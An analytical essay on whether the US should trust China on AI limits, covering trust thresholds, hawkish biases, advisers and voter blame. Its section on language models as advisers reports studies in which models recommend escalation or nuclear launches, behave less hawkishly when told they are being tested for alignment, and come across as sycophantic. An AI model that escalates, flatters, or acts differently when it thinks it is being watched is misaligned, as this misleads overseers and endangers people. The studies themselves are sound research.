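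Other scholars think states can learn something about each other. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, replied to an article in which Rosato made his case at greater length. Earlier, Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled how a state can reassure a rival with a costly signal, a gesture that a state planning to cheat would be less willing to make. Reassurance can work if trustworthy states will take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. China would therefore reassure a rival more by letting foreign inspectors into a data centre than by promising to respect a limit, since a state planning to cheat would make the same promise.

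### When either mistake could be permanent

Many people who write about AI strategy think C is enormous. They often speak of a "decisive strategic advantage", a term that the Lowy Institute traces to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means technology sufficient for "complete world domination". The advantage might come from the rapid self-improvement that Graylin doubts, or from cyberattacks that disable an adversary's military command. According to Transformer, this idea became popular in American policy circles during the Biden administration. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake". In a pair of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic describes a future in which authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and the best models make large-scale automated repression possible. If a country could never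 recover from losing the lead, even a threshold of 0.95 might be too low.

Others doubt that anyone could gain so much. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that neither side is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the other, because that would take a breakthrough its owner could defend. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also questions whether the first country to build an AI with general human abilities would have a lasting lead. The gain depends largely on how easily rivals can copy an advance, and Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that experts are divided on this. If copying is quick, a rival that cheated would not stay ahead for long, and C would be smaller.

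The argument from permanent loss resembles Pascal's wager, which Johnson and colleagues include among their examples of error management. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible gain was unlimited. Similarly, if misplaced trust were infinitely harmful and a needless race were not, the threshold would be 1 and no evidence of good faith could be enough. If both errors might be infinitely harmful, the formula gives no answer.

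A race might do permanent harm. Companies in a hurry could skip safety tests and lose control of an advanced system, or a government could put unreliable AI in charge of weapons. Babic and Wong (2026) warn in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* that mistrust could lead to an escalating conflict or the reckless use of AI in war. They compare AI competition to the Stag Hunt, a game in which hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. Even in that game, a hunter who expects the others to desert should go after the rabbit.

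The danger of the race affects both B and C. Suppose that trusting a cheat leaves the country 100 units worse off than mutual restraint would, and that a race between the two countries leaves it 40 units worse off. Racing a rival that would have complied then costs 40, so B is 40. Trusting a cheat costs 100, but racing the cheat would have cost 40 anyway, so C is only 60. Other levels of danger give different thresholds:

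| Harm from a race | C | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.20 |

This assumes that refusing an offer leads to the same race whether or not the offer was sincere. Under that assumption, anyone who wants 95 percent confidence before trusting China must think a race is only a twentieth as bad as a betrayal. That is a surprising view for someone who also thinks AI could give one country permanent control of the world, since a technology that powerful seems dangerous to build in a hurry. Supporters of racing might answer that a country with a large lead could slow down when the danger grew without losing its lead. B and C also depend on whether a lead of about six months is large enough for that, and nobody has measured either B or C.

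### Telling bias from caution

An observer who doesn't know B and C can still look for bias in how leaders form and revise their estimates of p. The decision to race doesn't establish bias by itself because, as McKay and Efferson show, many combinations of beliefs and perceived losses produce the same choice. A president who races may be too suspicious of China, or may judge China accurately and think a betrayal would be disastrous.

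One way to separate reasonable suspicion from bias would be to ask officials how likely China is to comply with an AI agreement, then ask again after briefing them on how badly a betrayal would hurt the United States. The briefing would contain no new information about China's intentions, so a lower second estimate would suggest bias. The briefing would have to leave out what China stood to gain from cheating, because a larger gain does make cheating more likely.

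Another test is how far officials change their minds when they get new evidence. Suppose they start with a 0.50 probability that China is sincere, and believe that 80 percent of sincere rivals would admit inspectors but only 20 percent of cheats would. If China admits inspectors, their estimate should rise to 0.80. Officials who require 0.95 before accepting a deal could agree with that estimate and still reasonably refuse. Officials whose estimate stayed near 0.50 would need to explain why it had barely changed.

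The same reasoning applies to bad news. Suppose 90 percent of cheats would build a large new data centre, but so would 60 percent of sincere rivals, who want it for ordinary business. Officials who started with a 0.70 probability that the rival was sincere should then drop to about 0.61. Treating the data centre as proof of cheating would be a bias, and so would ignoring it. Real evidence is seldom this neat. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan does not mention human-level AI and that its government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state-led push to build such AI would require. A reasonable sceptic should give this some weight, but published plans can leave things out, and several Chinese companies say they want to build human-level AI.

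Past forecasts could also help show whether suspicion is a bias. If officials gave each agreement in a long series a 60 percent chance of surviving, and rivals kept 85 percent of them, the officials were too suspicious. But this record would leave out the offers that governments refused, where excessive suspicion would have done the most harm.

Fear of blame should affect a president's choices less when the talks are secret or the president faces no more elections, but the effects of bias and caution should not weaken in those cases.

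## Whether groups and advisers correct hawkish biases

Most experiments on hawkish biases tested people who decided alone, but a president who received an offer from China would discuss it with advisers. Discussion might remove a bias if one adviser noticed a mistake the others had made, but it might change nothing if they all made the same mistake.

Groups are good at cancelling errors that differ from person to person. If some advisers overrate China's sincerity and others underrate it, their average may be close to the truth. A bias pushes most people in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it, and voting can make it worse. Suppose 45 percent of people would reject a plan from their own government and 60 percent would reject the same plan from a rival, a gap of 15 percentage points. If committees of five such people voted by majority without discussion, about 41 percent of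 the committees would reject their own government's plan and 68 percent would reject the rival's. The gap would grow to 27 points, so discussion would have to reduce the bias just to make the committees no more biased than their members.

### Three experiments on groups

Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments to test how groups affect hawkish biases. They studied the reactive devaluation of an adversary's proposals in one experiment and people's willingness to gamble when facing a loss in another.

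The remaining experiment concerned the intentionality bias, the tendency to assume that people meant to cause whatever their actions caused, especially if it was harmful. The philosopher Joshua Knobe demonstrated this in 2003 with a story about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme without caring how it will affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, most people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, most said the help was unintentional, although his attitude was the same in both versions. If a Chinese company's AI agent malfunctioned and damaged an American network, officials with this bias would be too quick to conclude that someone in China had planned an attack. Beijing could say through an incident channel that the damage was accidental, but the officials might not believe it.

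Researchers usually measure biases like these as Maoz and colleagues did, by giving people different versions of the same problem. They might describe a policy's results to some participants as lives saved and to others as lives lost. The size of the bias is the difference between the answers to the two versions. If groups corrected the bias, that difference would be smaller for groups than for individuals.

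Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as susceptible to hawkish biases as individuals. They tested hierarchical groups, which have a leader, and horizontal groups, whose members are equals, and neither structure significantly reduced the biases. Diverse groups were about as biased as more homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. The lack of a significant difference does not rule out a small improvement.

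The experiments show that deliberation fails to remove these biases, but they don't show that groups generally favor hawkish choices. A group that shared the individual's preference for sure gains, for example, might sign an AI agreement that locked in a lead.

A real cabinet also differs from a group assembled for an experiment. Its members have usually spent years on foreign policy, and they can ask intelligence agencies for more evidence and reconsider a question over several weeks, which might help them notice a mistake. But they also have careers and departments to protect, and an adviser who thinks the president is too suspicious may not say so. An experiment with temporary groups cannot show which of these influences is stronger.

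### Presidents and their advisers from Truman to Reagan

Records of real meetings can show how much advisers matter. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) uses records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. About 29 percent were formal National Security Council meetings, and the rest were informal. The researchers divided the records into 104,504 speech acts (uninterrupted contributions by one person) and gathered biographical facts about the 1,134 speakers.

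The researchers needed to measure how hawkish each speaker was without relying on the decisions they wanted to explain. They used Cold War surveys in which members of the American foreign policy elite had answered 15 questions on topics such as using force to contain communism. A machine learning model estimated how the answers varied with party, education, gender, decade of birth, and military and diplomatic experience, and then used the same facts to predict a hawkishness score for each speaker. At one meeting in 1954, President Eisenhower scored 0.38, while Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, scored 0.72. Scores based on biography are crude, and they don't change when an adviser changes their mind about a war.

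Presidents used these meetings to get advice. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of their speech acts asked for information or opinions, and 64 percent of the meetings included some debate. Hawks talked more about threats and violence, and doves talked more about diplomacy and the adversary's interests. Speakers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 percent more likely than those at the 20th to recommend conflict or coercive force.

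The presidents made 950 decisions about adversaries at these meetings. Of these, 702 were conflictual, such as making a threat or using force, and 248 were cooperative. To see how advice affected these decisions, Jost and colleagues averaged the advisers' scores at each meeting, giving more weight to those who spoke more often. With other conditions at their average, the expected number of conflictual decisions per meeting tripled, from 0.14 with the most dovish mix of advisers to 0.42 with the most hawkish.

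Few presidents could change their advice that much. A more realistic change would be to replace Radford with Robert Anderson, the deputy secretary of defense, whose score was 0.45. If Radford had made a fifth of the advisers' contributions, replacing him would reduce the expected number of conflictual decisions by about 15 percent, by the same estimates and with all else equal. The president's own score made almost no difference, though eight presidents are too few to be sure.

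One objection is that presidents who already want a confrontation may appoint hawks or invite them to the meeting. Jost and colleagues therefore accounted for each meeting's topics and also compared meetings within the same administration. They found that hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, which would be odd if presidents simply hired people who agreed with them. In a separate analysis that did not use the meetings, the United States entered more military disputes in months when its senior advisers were more hawkish. These checks weaken the objection, but a president's mood on a given day could still influence both whom he consulted and what he decided.

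Advisers' influence also seems to have been fairly constant across leaders and situations. Earlier work by the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders suggested that experienced leaders, and dovish leaders with dovish advisers, might be harder to sway. Jost and colleagues found no significant evidence of either pattern. Hawkish advisers mattered both during and outside international crises, and the results were generally similar when the researchers excluded decisions about the Soviet Union.

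Kahneman and Renshon's claim also requires that a hawk move a president further than an equally outspoken dove does. Jost and colleagues estimated a single relationship between advisers' average hawkishness and decisions, so in their model replacing a hawk with a dove reduces conflict as much as the reverse increases it. The large share of conflictual decisions isn't evidence of hawks having more influence either, because the Cold War may have called for many of them, and under President Ford cooperative decisions outnumbered conflictual ones by 36 to 20. The study does suggest that a president cannot count on advice to correct a hawkish bias, because its effect depends on who gives it.

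### Language models as advisers

Presidents may soon get some of their advice, directly or through their staff, from large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. American national security agencies have begun to use them, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), and developers are working on tools that would suggest courses of action to senior officials. Fear of voters could not explain a hawkish recommendation from a model, but models learn from human writing and might reproduce its biases.

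The first studies, from 2024, were worrying. Rivera and colleagues had five language models play countries in a simulated crisis, and all five were prone to sudden escalation. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. The comparison with experts is better evidence of a hawkish bias than a model's escalation rate alone, but the experts may have been biased too, and the models in both studies are now old.

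Later studies have found large differences between models. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI had seven models choose between preset responses to foreign policy scenarios. Qwen2, a Chinese model, chose the escalatory response almost 45 percent of the time, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*. Two American models were about as escalatory. Elbaum and Panter note that one of them, Llama 3.1, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also American.

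A larger study from August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country that the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Nearly all of these recommended threats, and every model recommended using the weapons less than 2 percent of the time.

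These results undercut CSIS's warning in May, before the Trump–Xi summit in Beijing, that Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek, were dangerously escalatory. CSIS said that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time in an earlier version of the nuclear study. In the August study, GLM and DeepSeek recommended nuclear threats most often, but ERNIE, also Chinese, was the least escalatory of the eight models. Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to where the developers are based.

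Jensen and colleagues also asked the models whether a country should cooperate with an agreement to limit nuclear weapons or their spread, the closest any of these studies comes to an AI restraint agreement. GLM advised against cooperating 72 percent of the time and Gemini 69 percent, while ERNIE advised cooperating 59 percent of the time. A model's restraint in a crisis did not predict its answers about cooperation. Claude, for example, never recommended using nuclear weapons but rejected cooperation more often than five of the other seven models.

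A refusal rate of 70 percent could be reasonable rather than hawkish if the scenarios made betrayal likely or very harmful. Jensen and colleagues did not define correct answers or collect answers from human experts, so there is no benchmark for the models' choices. The format probably also exaggerated the refusals. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of the arms control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 responses, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as a negotiator might well do.

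Models' advice also depends on which country they are advising, though not in a consistent direction. In the 2025 study, models usually recommended intervention more readily to the United States, Britain and India than to China and Russia. In the nuclear study, they recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons least often to the United States (10 percent) and most often to North Korea (31 percent). Some of this may reflect real policy, since a quarter of a sample of responses advising China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

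A model can give different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others. An official who asked once might mistake a chance answer for one the model gives consistently.

### What prompts and deliberation change

Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how hawkish a language model's answers are. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, told 20 models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Their average was 20.7, and the chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 of them. When Chupilkin added a sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3. Both averages are low, but the drop means that a model's behaviour in a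 test may be a poor guide to its advice in a real crisis. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports that in a simulated dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt encouraged coercion, and that appeals to norms strongly reduced escalation.

The language of the prompt can matter too. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win and that a launch would win immediately, and it did not mention civilians or ethics. These are the launch rates for three of the models, with the English prompt first and the Japanese second:

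| Position of the model's country | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 90% / 43% | 97% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
| Level with the opponent | 0% / 0% | 93% / 17% | 100% / 93% |
| Winning easily | 0% / 0% | 40% / 0% | 100% / 97% |

Touchent's game does not test for hawkish bias because it gave the models nothing to be suspicious about. A model that launched was pursuing the goal in its instructions without regard for the victims.

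In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders, not advisers, in 21 nuclear crises. Eight of the 30 possible moves were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. Payne suggests that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation, which resembles a leader's fear of looking weak.

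But one of Payne's models also made the opposite mistake. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression, held back and lost all four times. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight games. Every game ended with a winner, so the models had less reason than real leaders to value an outcome where both sides held back.

Asking a model to deliberate has had mixed effects. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' simulation with a small model, Mistral-7B, and scored how much it escalated. The average score fell by 28 percent when they instructed the model to think first about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary. It fell by 57 percent when they instructed the model to think about de-escalation, but that instruction itself favored restraint. Touchent found the reverse when he instructed Claude Sonnet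 to write out all its analysis in English. Its launch rate when it was winning easily rose from 40 to 93 percent, but was 37 percent when he added an instruction to reason in Japanese to the same English prompt. Deliberation seems to help when it makes a model consider risks or victims it would otherwise ignore, but can do harm when it only makes the model pursue its goal more thoroughly.

Advice from a model also might not change what a leader does. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. This is weak evidence about presidents, because the donors decided alone and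 advisers did seem to influence presidents in the meetings that Jost and colleagues studied. Participants also found the chatbots more sycophantic than people, and a sycophantic adviser would be unlikely to tell a president that their suspicion had gone too far.

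## Why leaders are punished for cooperation that a rival exploits

A president who got good advice would still have to worry about voters. Even if every adviser thought China would probably keep to a limit on AI, the president might expect to lose office if the advisers turned out to be wrong. Two studies offer evidence on whether that fear is realistic. One tracked the careers of real leaders, and the other was a survey in which members of the British public judged a government after it had tried to change a threatening country's behaviour.

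### Leaders' careers and a British experiment

Colaresi found that leaders were more likely to lose office after over-cooperation, meaning an offer of cooperation that a rival did not return. He called these leaders doves. He concluded that leaders have a domestic reason to keep a rivalry going. He used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a leader who is still in office will lose it in the next period, and how that chance varies with the leader's choices and circumstances. The analysis can include leaders who were still in power when the data end in 1990, because they are known to have lasted at least that long.

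In the study, every dove made an offer that the rival did not reciprocate, so the result applies only to failed cooperation. It is not evidence that voters would punish a president for an AI agreement that China kept.

It is harder to tell whether the failed offers caused the leaders to lose office. A leader in trouble at home might gamble on a diplomatic success, and a rival might see little point in answering someone who would soon be gone. Weakness at home would then explain both the failed offer and the loss of office. The record could also understate the penalty for an average leader, if leaders who expected severe punishment never made an offer and those who did had the least to fear.

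An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide what the government did and how it turned out. Davies and Johns (2016), in *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation*, asked people in a British survey to evaluate their government's handling of a country that was starting to acquire nuclear weapons and seemed to threaten Britain. The government either offered an inducement, meaning a reward for changing course, or took a more hawkish approach, and its policy either worked or failed. People generally preferred policies that worked, but when the policy failed, they had more sympathy for a hawkish government than for one that had offered an inducement. If voters reward both kinds of success equally, a government that cares only about its popularity should choose the hawkish policy whenever the two are equally likely to work. Davies and Johns think this explains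 why governments seldom use inducements.

Davies and Johns show that voters are harder on misplaced trust than on justified suspicion that achieved nothing. In their experiment, the hawkish policy failed when the other country refused to change, so the government had been right to think it dangerous. The AI equivalent is a president who races a rival that would have cheated anyway. A full test of blame asymmetry would compare misplaced trust with misplaced suspicion, in which a government takes a hard line against a country that had been ready to stop and the public learns of it. Voters may be harder on misplaced trust there too, but the experiment did not test this.

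Voters also seem to treat doves differently depending on how dangerous the world looks. *Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation Differ for Hawks and Doves*, a Journal of Politics blog post by the political scientist Jeff Carter, summarises his study of leaders between 1919 and 2001. Doves were more likely than hawks to lose power when conditions such as an international rivalry or a territorial dispute made a crisis likely, but not when a crisis was unlikely. Carter defines doves by their general reluctance to use force, so some of them may never have made a rival an offer. Since the United States and China are rivals, an American dove might be at a disadvantage even before proposing a limit on AI.

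Carter also found that when a crisis is likely, new leaders tend to be more hawkish than the ones they replace. Chinese leaders who noticed this might hesitate to sign an agreement with a dovish president, because the next one could abandon it. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) found that hawks are better placed than doves to begin a reconciliation, so a president known as a hawk would have less trouble at home.

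### Why a betrayal attracts blame

One possible reason is that a betrayal follows from a decision that everyone can identify. People react more strongly to a loss that someone chose to inflict than to the same loss from chance, as a 1995 experiment by Sally Blount showed. She used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. According to *The Sucker Norm* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2009), most people said they would accept any amount when a computer picked the division at random, but they were much more likely to refuse anything well below half when another player picked it.

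If a president signed an AI agreement and China broke it, voters would know whose decision had exposed them to the loss. The harm from a race would come from thousands of decisions by companies, officials and foreign governments over many years, so voters might see it as bad luck, even though any one of those decisions could have been different.

Betrayal also hurts more than an ordinary loss. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) gave people a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that would pay either $15 or $8. For some, another participant decided the result, and could either split the money evenly, $15 each, or take $22 and leave the first player $8. For others, the researchers drew a marble from an urn, and the possible payments to each player were unchanged. Before learning the odds, the first players stated the lowest probability of getting $15 at which they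 would take the gamble.

Each player's answer is a trust threshold, the lowest chance of winning at which they would gamble. Losing the gamble leaves a player $2 worse off than taking the certain $10, and winning leaves them $5 better off. A player who cares only about average winnings would therefore have a threshold of 2/(2 + 5), or about 0.29. The average threshold was 0.32 for players who faced the urn and 0.54 for players who faced a person. By the same formula, the first group treated the $2 loss as a loss of about $2.35, and the second group treated it as a loss of about $5.87. The possibility of betrayal therefore added roughly $3.50 to the implied loss. Only 60 people made these two decisions, so the exact figures are not reliable.

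*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) combined the American results with new experiments in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey, and found the same pattern overall. Across the six countries, people asked for a 15-percentage-point better chance of a good outcome when it depended on a person rather than on chance. The gap was 22 points in the United States and 9 in China, where it was not statistically significant. This is poor evidence that Chinese leaders mind betrayal less than American leaders do, because only 21 Chinese students made each decision and the difference between the two countries was not significant either.

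Bohnet and colleagues suggest that a political leader would rather run a 1 percent risk of dying in an accident than a 0.8 percent risk of being killed by a subordinate. By the same reasoning, a president, and perhaps voters too, might prefer a race with a 1 percent chance of a disastrous accident to an agreement with a 0.8 percent chance of an equally disastrous betrayal. But aversion to betrayal does not by itself explain why voters would blame the president. Bohnet and colleagues cite work by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, who found that people would punish an intentional betrayal more than an accidental failure that did the same damage, but that punishment was for the betrayer. If Beijing broke an AI agreement, voters could direct their anger at Beijing and even rally behind the president it had deceived.

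They are less likely to do so if they think the president was a fool. Wilkinson-Ryan argues that people who fall for a trick get as much scorn as pity, because they agreed to take part. Someone who buys a fake lottery ticket is seen as a sucker rather than as unlucky, like someone whose real ticket doesn't win. Victims often see themselves this way too. *Feeling Duped* (Vohs, Baumeister and Chin, 2007) describes feeling duped as an unpleasant, self-conscious emotion that threatens to turn into self-blame, and calls the motive to avoid it "sugrophobia". This motive is much stronger in some people than in others.

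This fear can make people give up money. *The sucker's dilemma*, in Popular Science, recounts an experiment in which participants squeezed rubber balls for 30 seconds and could earn money based on how much air they and an unseen partner pumped. Those who thought their partner was less able pumped hard, apparently willing to make up the difference. Those who thought their partner was able but lazy slacked off, even though they earned less as a result.

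American voters might likewise accept an agreement under which China contributed less to joint safety testing because it had fewer experts. They would probably be less forgiving if they thought China was holding experts back, even if the tests still made Americans safer. Voters who had supported the agreement would have been duped along with the president, and might find it easier to blame the president than themselves.

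People also refuse to cooperate out of greed, which may be a stronger motive than fear of being a sucker. Wilkinson-Ryan notes that greed mattered more than fear in several experiments on social dilemmas, in which everyone gains from cooperation but each person can gain more by cheating. A president could likewise race in the hope of winning, in which case protection from blame would do little to make an agreement more attractive.

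Voters could reasonably think somewhat less of a president who is deceived. Suppose half of presidents are gullible, and that gullible and careful presidents sign equally many agreements. If rivals break 40 percent of the agreements that gullible presidents sign and 20 percent of those that careful ones sign, voters who see a betrayal should raise their estimate that their president is gullible from 50 to about 67 percent. Still, a third of the presidents they punished on this evidence would have been careful. A needless race could also be evidence of poor judgment, if voters knew that it was needless.

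People also tend to judge an unusual act more harshly than a decision to carry on as before. Kahneman and Tversky asked people about two investors who had each missed the same $1,200 gain. One had considered switching to a better company's shares but kept his own, while the other had owned the better shares and sold them. Nearly everyone thought the one who sold would feel more regret. The question was about regret rather than blame, but both depend on how easily people can imagine a different choice. In Wilkinson-Ryan's example, someone who misses a flight by five minutes can think of many ways to have saved that time, which is harder for someone who was an hour late.

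The available alternatives matter even when nobody has broken with habit. In another ultimatum experiment she describes, most people rejected an offer of two units out of ten when the proposer could have offered an even split. They accepted it more often when the proposer's only alternative was to keep two and give them eight.

If a president signed an AI agreement and China broke it, voters could easily picture the alternative, because the United States had been racing until then. If a president kept racing and the race went badly, they would have to imagine an agreement that had never existed and a China that would have kept it. Voters who believed that the only alternative to racing was Chinese domination would forgive a great deal of harm. After ten years of a successful agreement, however, cooperation would be the default, and a president who abandoned it might get most of the blame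 if the race that followed went badly.

### When voters punish belligerence

Voters do not always prefer the tougher leader. In political science, an "audience cost" is the support a leader loses by making a public threat and then backing down. The usual explanation is that voters dislike inconsistency. In a 2016 experiment, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger confirmed that leaders lose support when they fail to carry out a threat, but pointed out that voters might also be punishing them for having been belligerent. Suppose a president threatened to outbuild China in AI and later accepted a limit. Some voters might object to the retreat and others to the original threat, but only the first group would give the president a reason to keep racing.

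Presidents have some control over the size of this penalty. Trager and Vavreck's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* used a large randomised experiment to measure approval of a president at every possible outcome of an international crisis, including outcomes that a real president would try to avoid. It found that presidents can determine, before any fighting begins, how much support they would lose by backing down. A president who keeps telling voters that America must win the AI race may be creating much of the blame that would follow an agreement, and could reduce it by talking about the race less. Approval was highest when the foreign state made a concession, which suggests that an agreement would be easier to defend if China visibly gave something up.

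Voters also care about fairness. In *A Preference for War*, a survey experiment about international disputes, Gottfried and Trager found that in some conflicts leaders gain the most approval from an equal division of whatever the two countries want. Leaders offered less have a political reason to take risks, and so may prefer war to a poor compromise. An equal limit on the size of AI models might therefore be popular, unless voters thought America's lead entitled it to more.

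Gottfried and Trager also found that aggressive talk by a foreign leader made war more rewarding for a president and compromise less rewarding. A threatening speech in Beijing could make an AI agreement harder to defend in Washington, even if China was just as likely to comply as before. Chinese leaders who wanted an agreement would have a reason to speak mildly, but they would also have to consider their domestic audiences.

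Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson analysed wars from 1816 to 1975 and found that leaders who took their countries into war risked losing office. If voters also punished leaders for fuelling an arms race, fear of blame would restrain racing as well as cooperation. But Carter doubts that voters consistently punish leaders who start conflicts, because in his data voters favour hawks when a crisis is most likely.

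The two findings are compatible if voters want a hawk while a threat is growing but turn against the leader once a war has begun. For AI, voters would then encourage a race and punish the president for it only after it had caused harm. That punishment would deter a president from racing only if the president foresaw it and expected to be in office when it came.

### Whether a harmful AI race would resemble a failed war

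When a war fails, people can usually recognise the failure, count the dead and identify the leader who chose to fight. Some of the harm an AI race could do would be similarly easy to recognise and trace to a leader. If a president put an unreliable AI system in charge of weapons and it attacked the wrong target, voters could point to a single event and would know to blame the president. A war between the United States and China that grew out of the race would be even more visible, although each government would presumably accuse the other of starting it.

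Much of the harm would be less obvious. If money went to data centres instead of hospitals, there would be no single day on which the policy had clearly failed. An accident at an AI company could be sudden and terrible, but investigators might trace it to engineers who skipped a test. Their employer might say it was trying to keep up with a competitor, and the president might say that China had left the country no choice. Each explanation could be partly true. If the race had begun under an earlier president, it would be even harder to say who was responsible.

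An example with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose voters would be equally angry about a betrayal and about a disaster caused by the race, and each would produce 90 units of blame. There is an 80 percent chance that a betrayal would come to light while the president was in office, and the president would receive all the blame, so the expected penalty is 90 × 0.8 = 72. There is only a 40 percent chance that the disaster would happen during the same presidency, and voters would assign the president a quarter of the blame, with the rest going to companies, other politicians and China. The expected penalty is then 90 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 9. The president's expected penalty for misplaced trust is eight times as large, even though voters would be no angrier about it.

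For a leader to be blamed, someone also has to press the accusation. Colaresi's *Scare Tactics* describes "rivalry outbidding", in which members of a country's elite gain from stirring up fear of a rival, adding to the pressure not to give in to that rival. A politician who wanted the president's job could campaign on a Chinese betrayal. Fewer people would gain from proving that a race had been needless, especially if the opposition had demanded the race and AI companies had profited from it. The victims of an accident would have a strong motive to ask why the companies had hurried, but they might sue a company before they blamed a president.

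A refused offer could make responsibility clearer. If China publicly proposed a specific limit, the president rejected it, and a model above that limit later caused a disaster, voters could again blame a specific decision made on a known date. The president could still argue that China would have cheated, which would be hard to disprove because nobody could know whether China would have complied. But an opponent would have a much simpler case than if China had made no offer. A president who worried about this would have a reason to keep offers private, or to answer with a demand that China would reject.

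None of these studies measured blame for fuelling an arms race with a rival that would have held back. Colaresi measured losses of office, Davies and Johns measured reactions to failed policies towards a country that did not change, and the other experiments concerned threats, compromise and war. A survey experiment could measure this blame. Levy, McKoy and colleagues ran a similar experiment on broken commitments in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, comparing reactions to presidents who retreated from threats with reactions to presidents who entered conflicts they had promised to avoid.

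In a survey about AI, every respondent could read that China had offered a two-year limit and that American intelligence thought it 60 percent likely to comply. One group would then read that the president accepted and China cheated. A second would read that the president refused, a race followed, and documents later showed China had been ready to comply. A third would read the same account as the second, but without the documents. The harm to the United States would be the same in every case.

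If approval fell more after the betrayal than in the group that read the documents, voters would be punishing misplaced trust more severely than misplaced suspicion. If it fell equally in those two groups but much less in the group that never learned the truth, the asymmetry would come from voters' ignorance. In that case, disclosing more about refused offers might make presidents more careful about racing. Disclosure would not be enough if voters simply minded betrayal more.

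## A survey experiment on making peace with China, and the advantage of hawks

An experiment about the Arctic comes close to half of this design. In April and May 2017, the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks asked a representative sample of 1,200 Americans to imagine the year 2027, with relations between the United States and China very tense and the Arctic a likely flash point (Mattes and Weeks 2018). Respondents read about a fictional President Richards, known as either a hawk or a dove. In half of the versions, he made a conciliatory move by withdrawing troops and cancelling military exercises in the Arctic, and in the other half he kept to the status quo. Respondents said whether they approved of how he was doing his job. They then learned whether China had responded to his gesture with friendship or had taken advantage of it, and gave their opinion again.

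Conciliation was unpopular whoever tried it, but it raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and only 12 for a hawk. The 23-point difference is one measure of the hawk's advantage, the smaller domestic penalty that a leader known as a hawk pays for conciliation. The advantage remained after respondents learned what China had done:

| President's reputation | Before China responded | China responded with friendship | China took advantage |
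|---|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | Disapproval up 35 points | Still a penalty | Larger penalty than for a hawk |
| **Hawk** | Disapproval up 12 points | A reward | Smaller penalty than for a dove |

If about 300 people read each combination of reputation and policy, sampling error would be at most about 11 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain a 23-point gap.

The most surprising result is that the dovish president lost support even when China reciprocated, so misplaced trust is not the only political risk a dove faces in making an offer. Colaresi could not have found this because he studied only failed offers.

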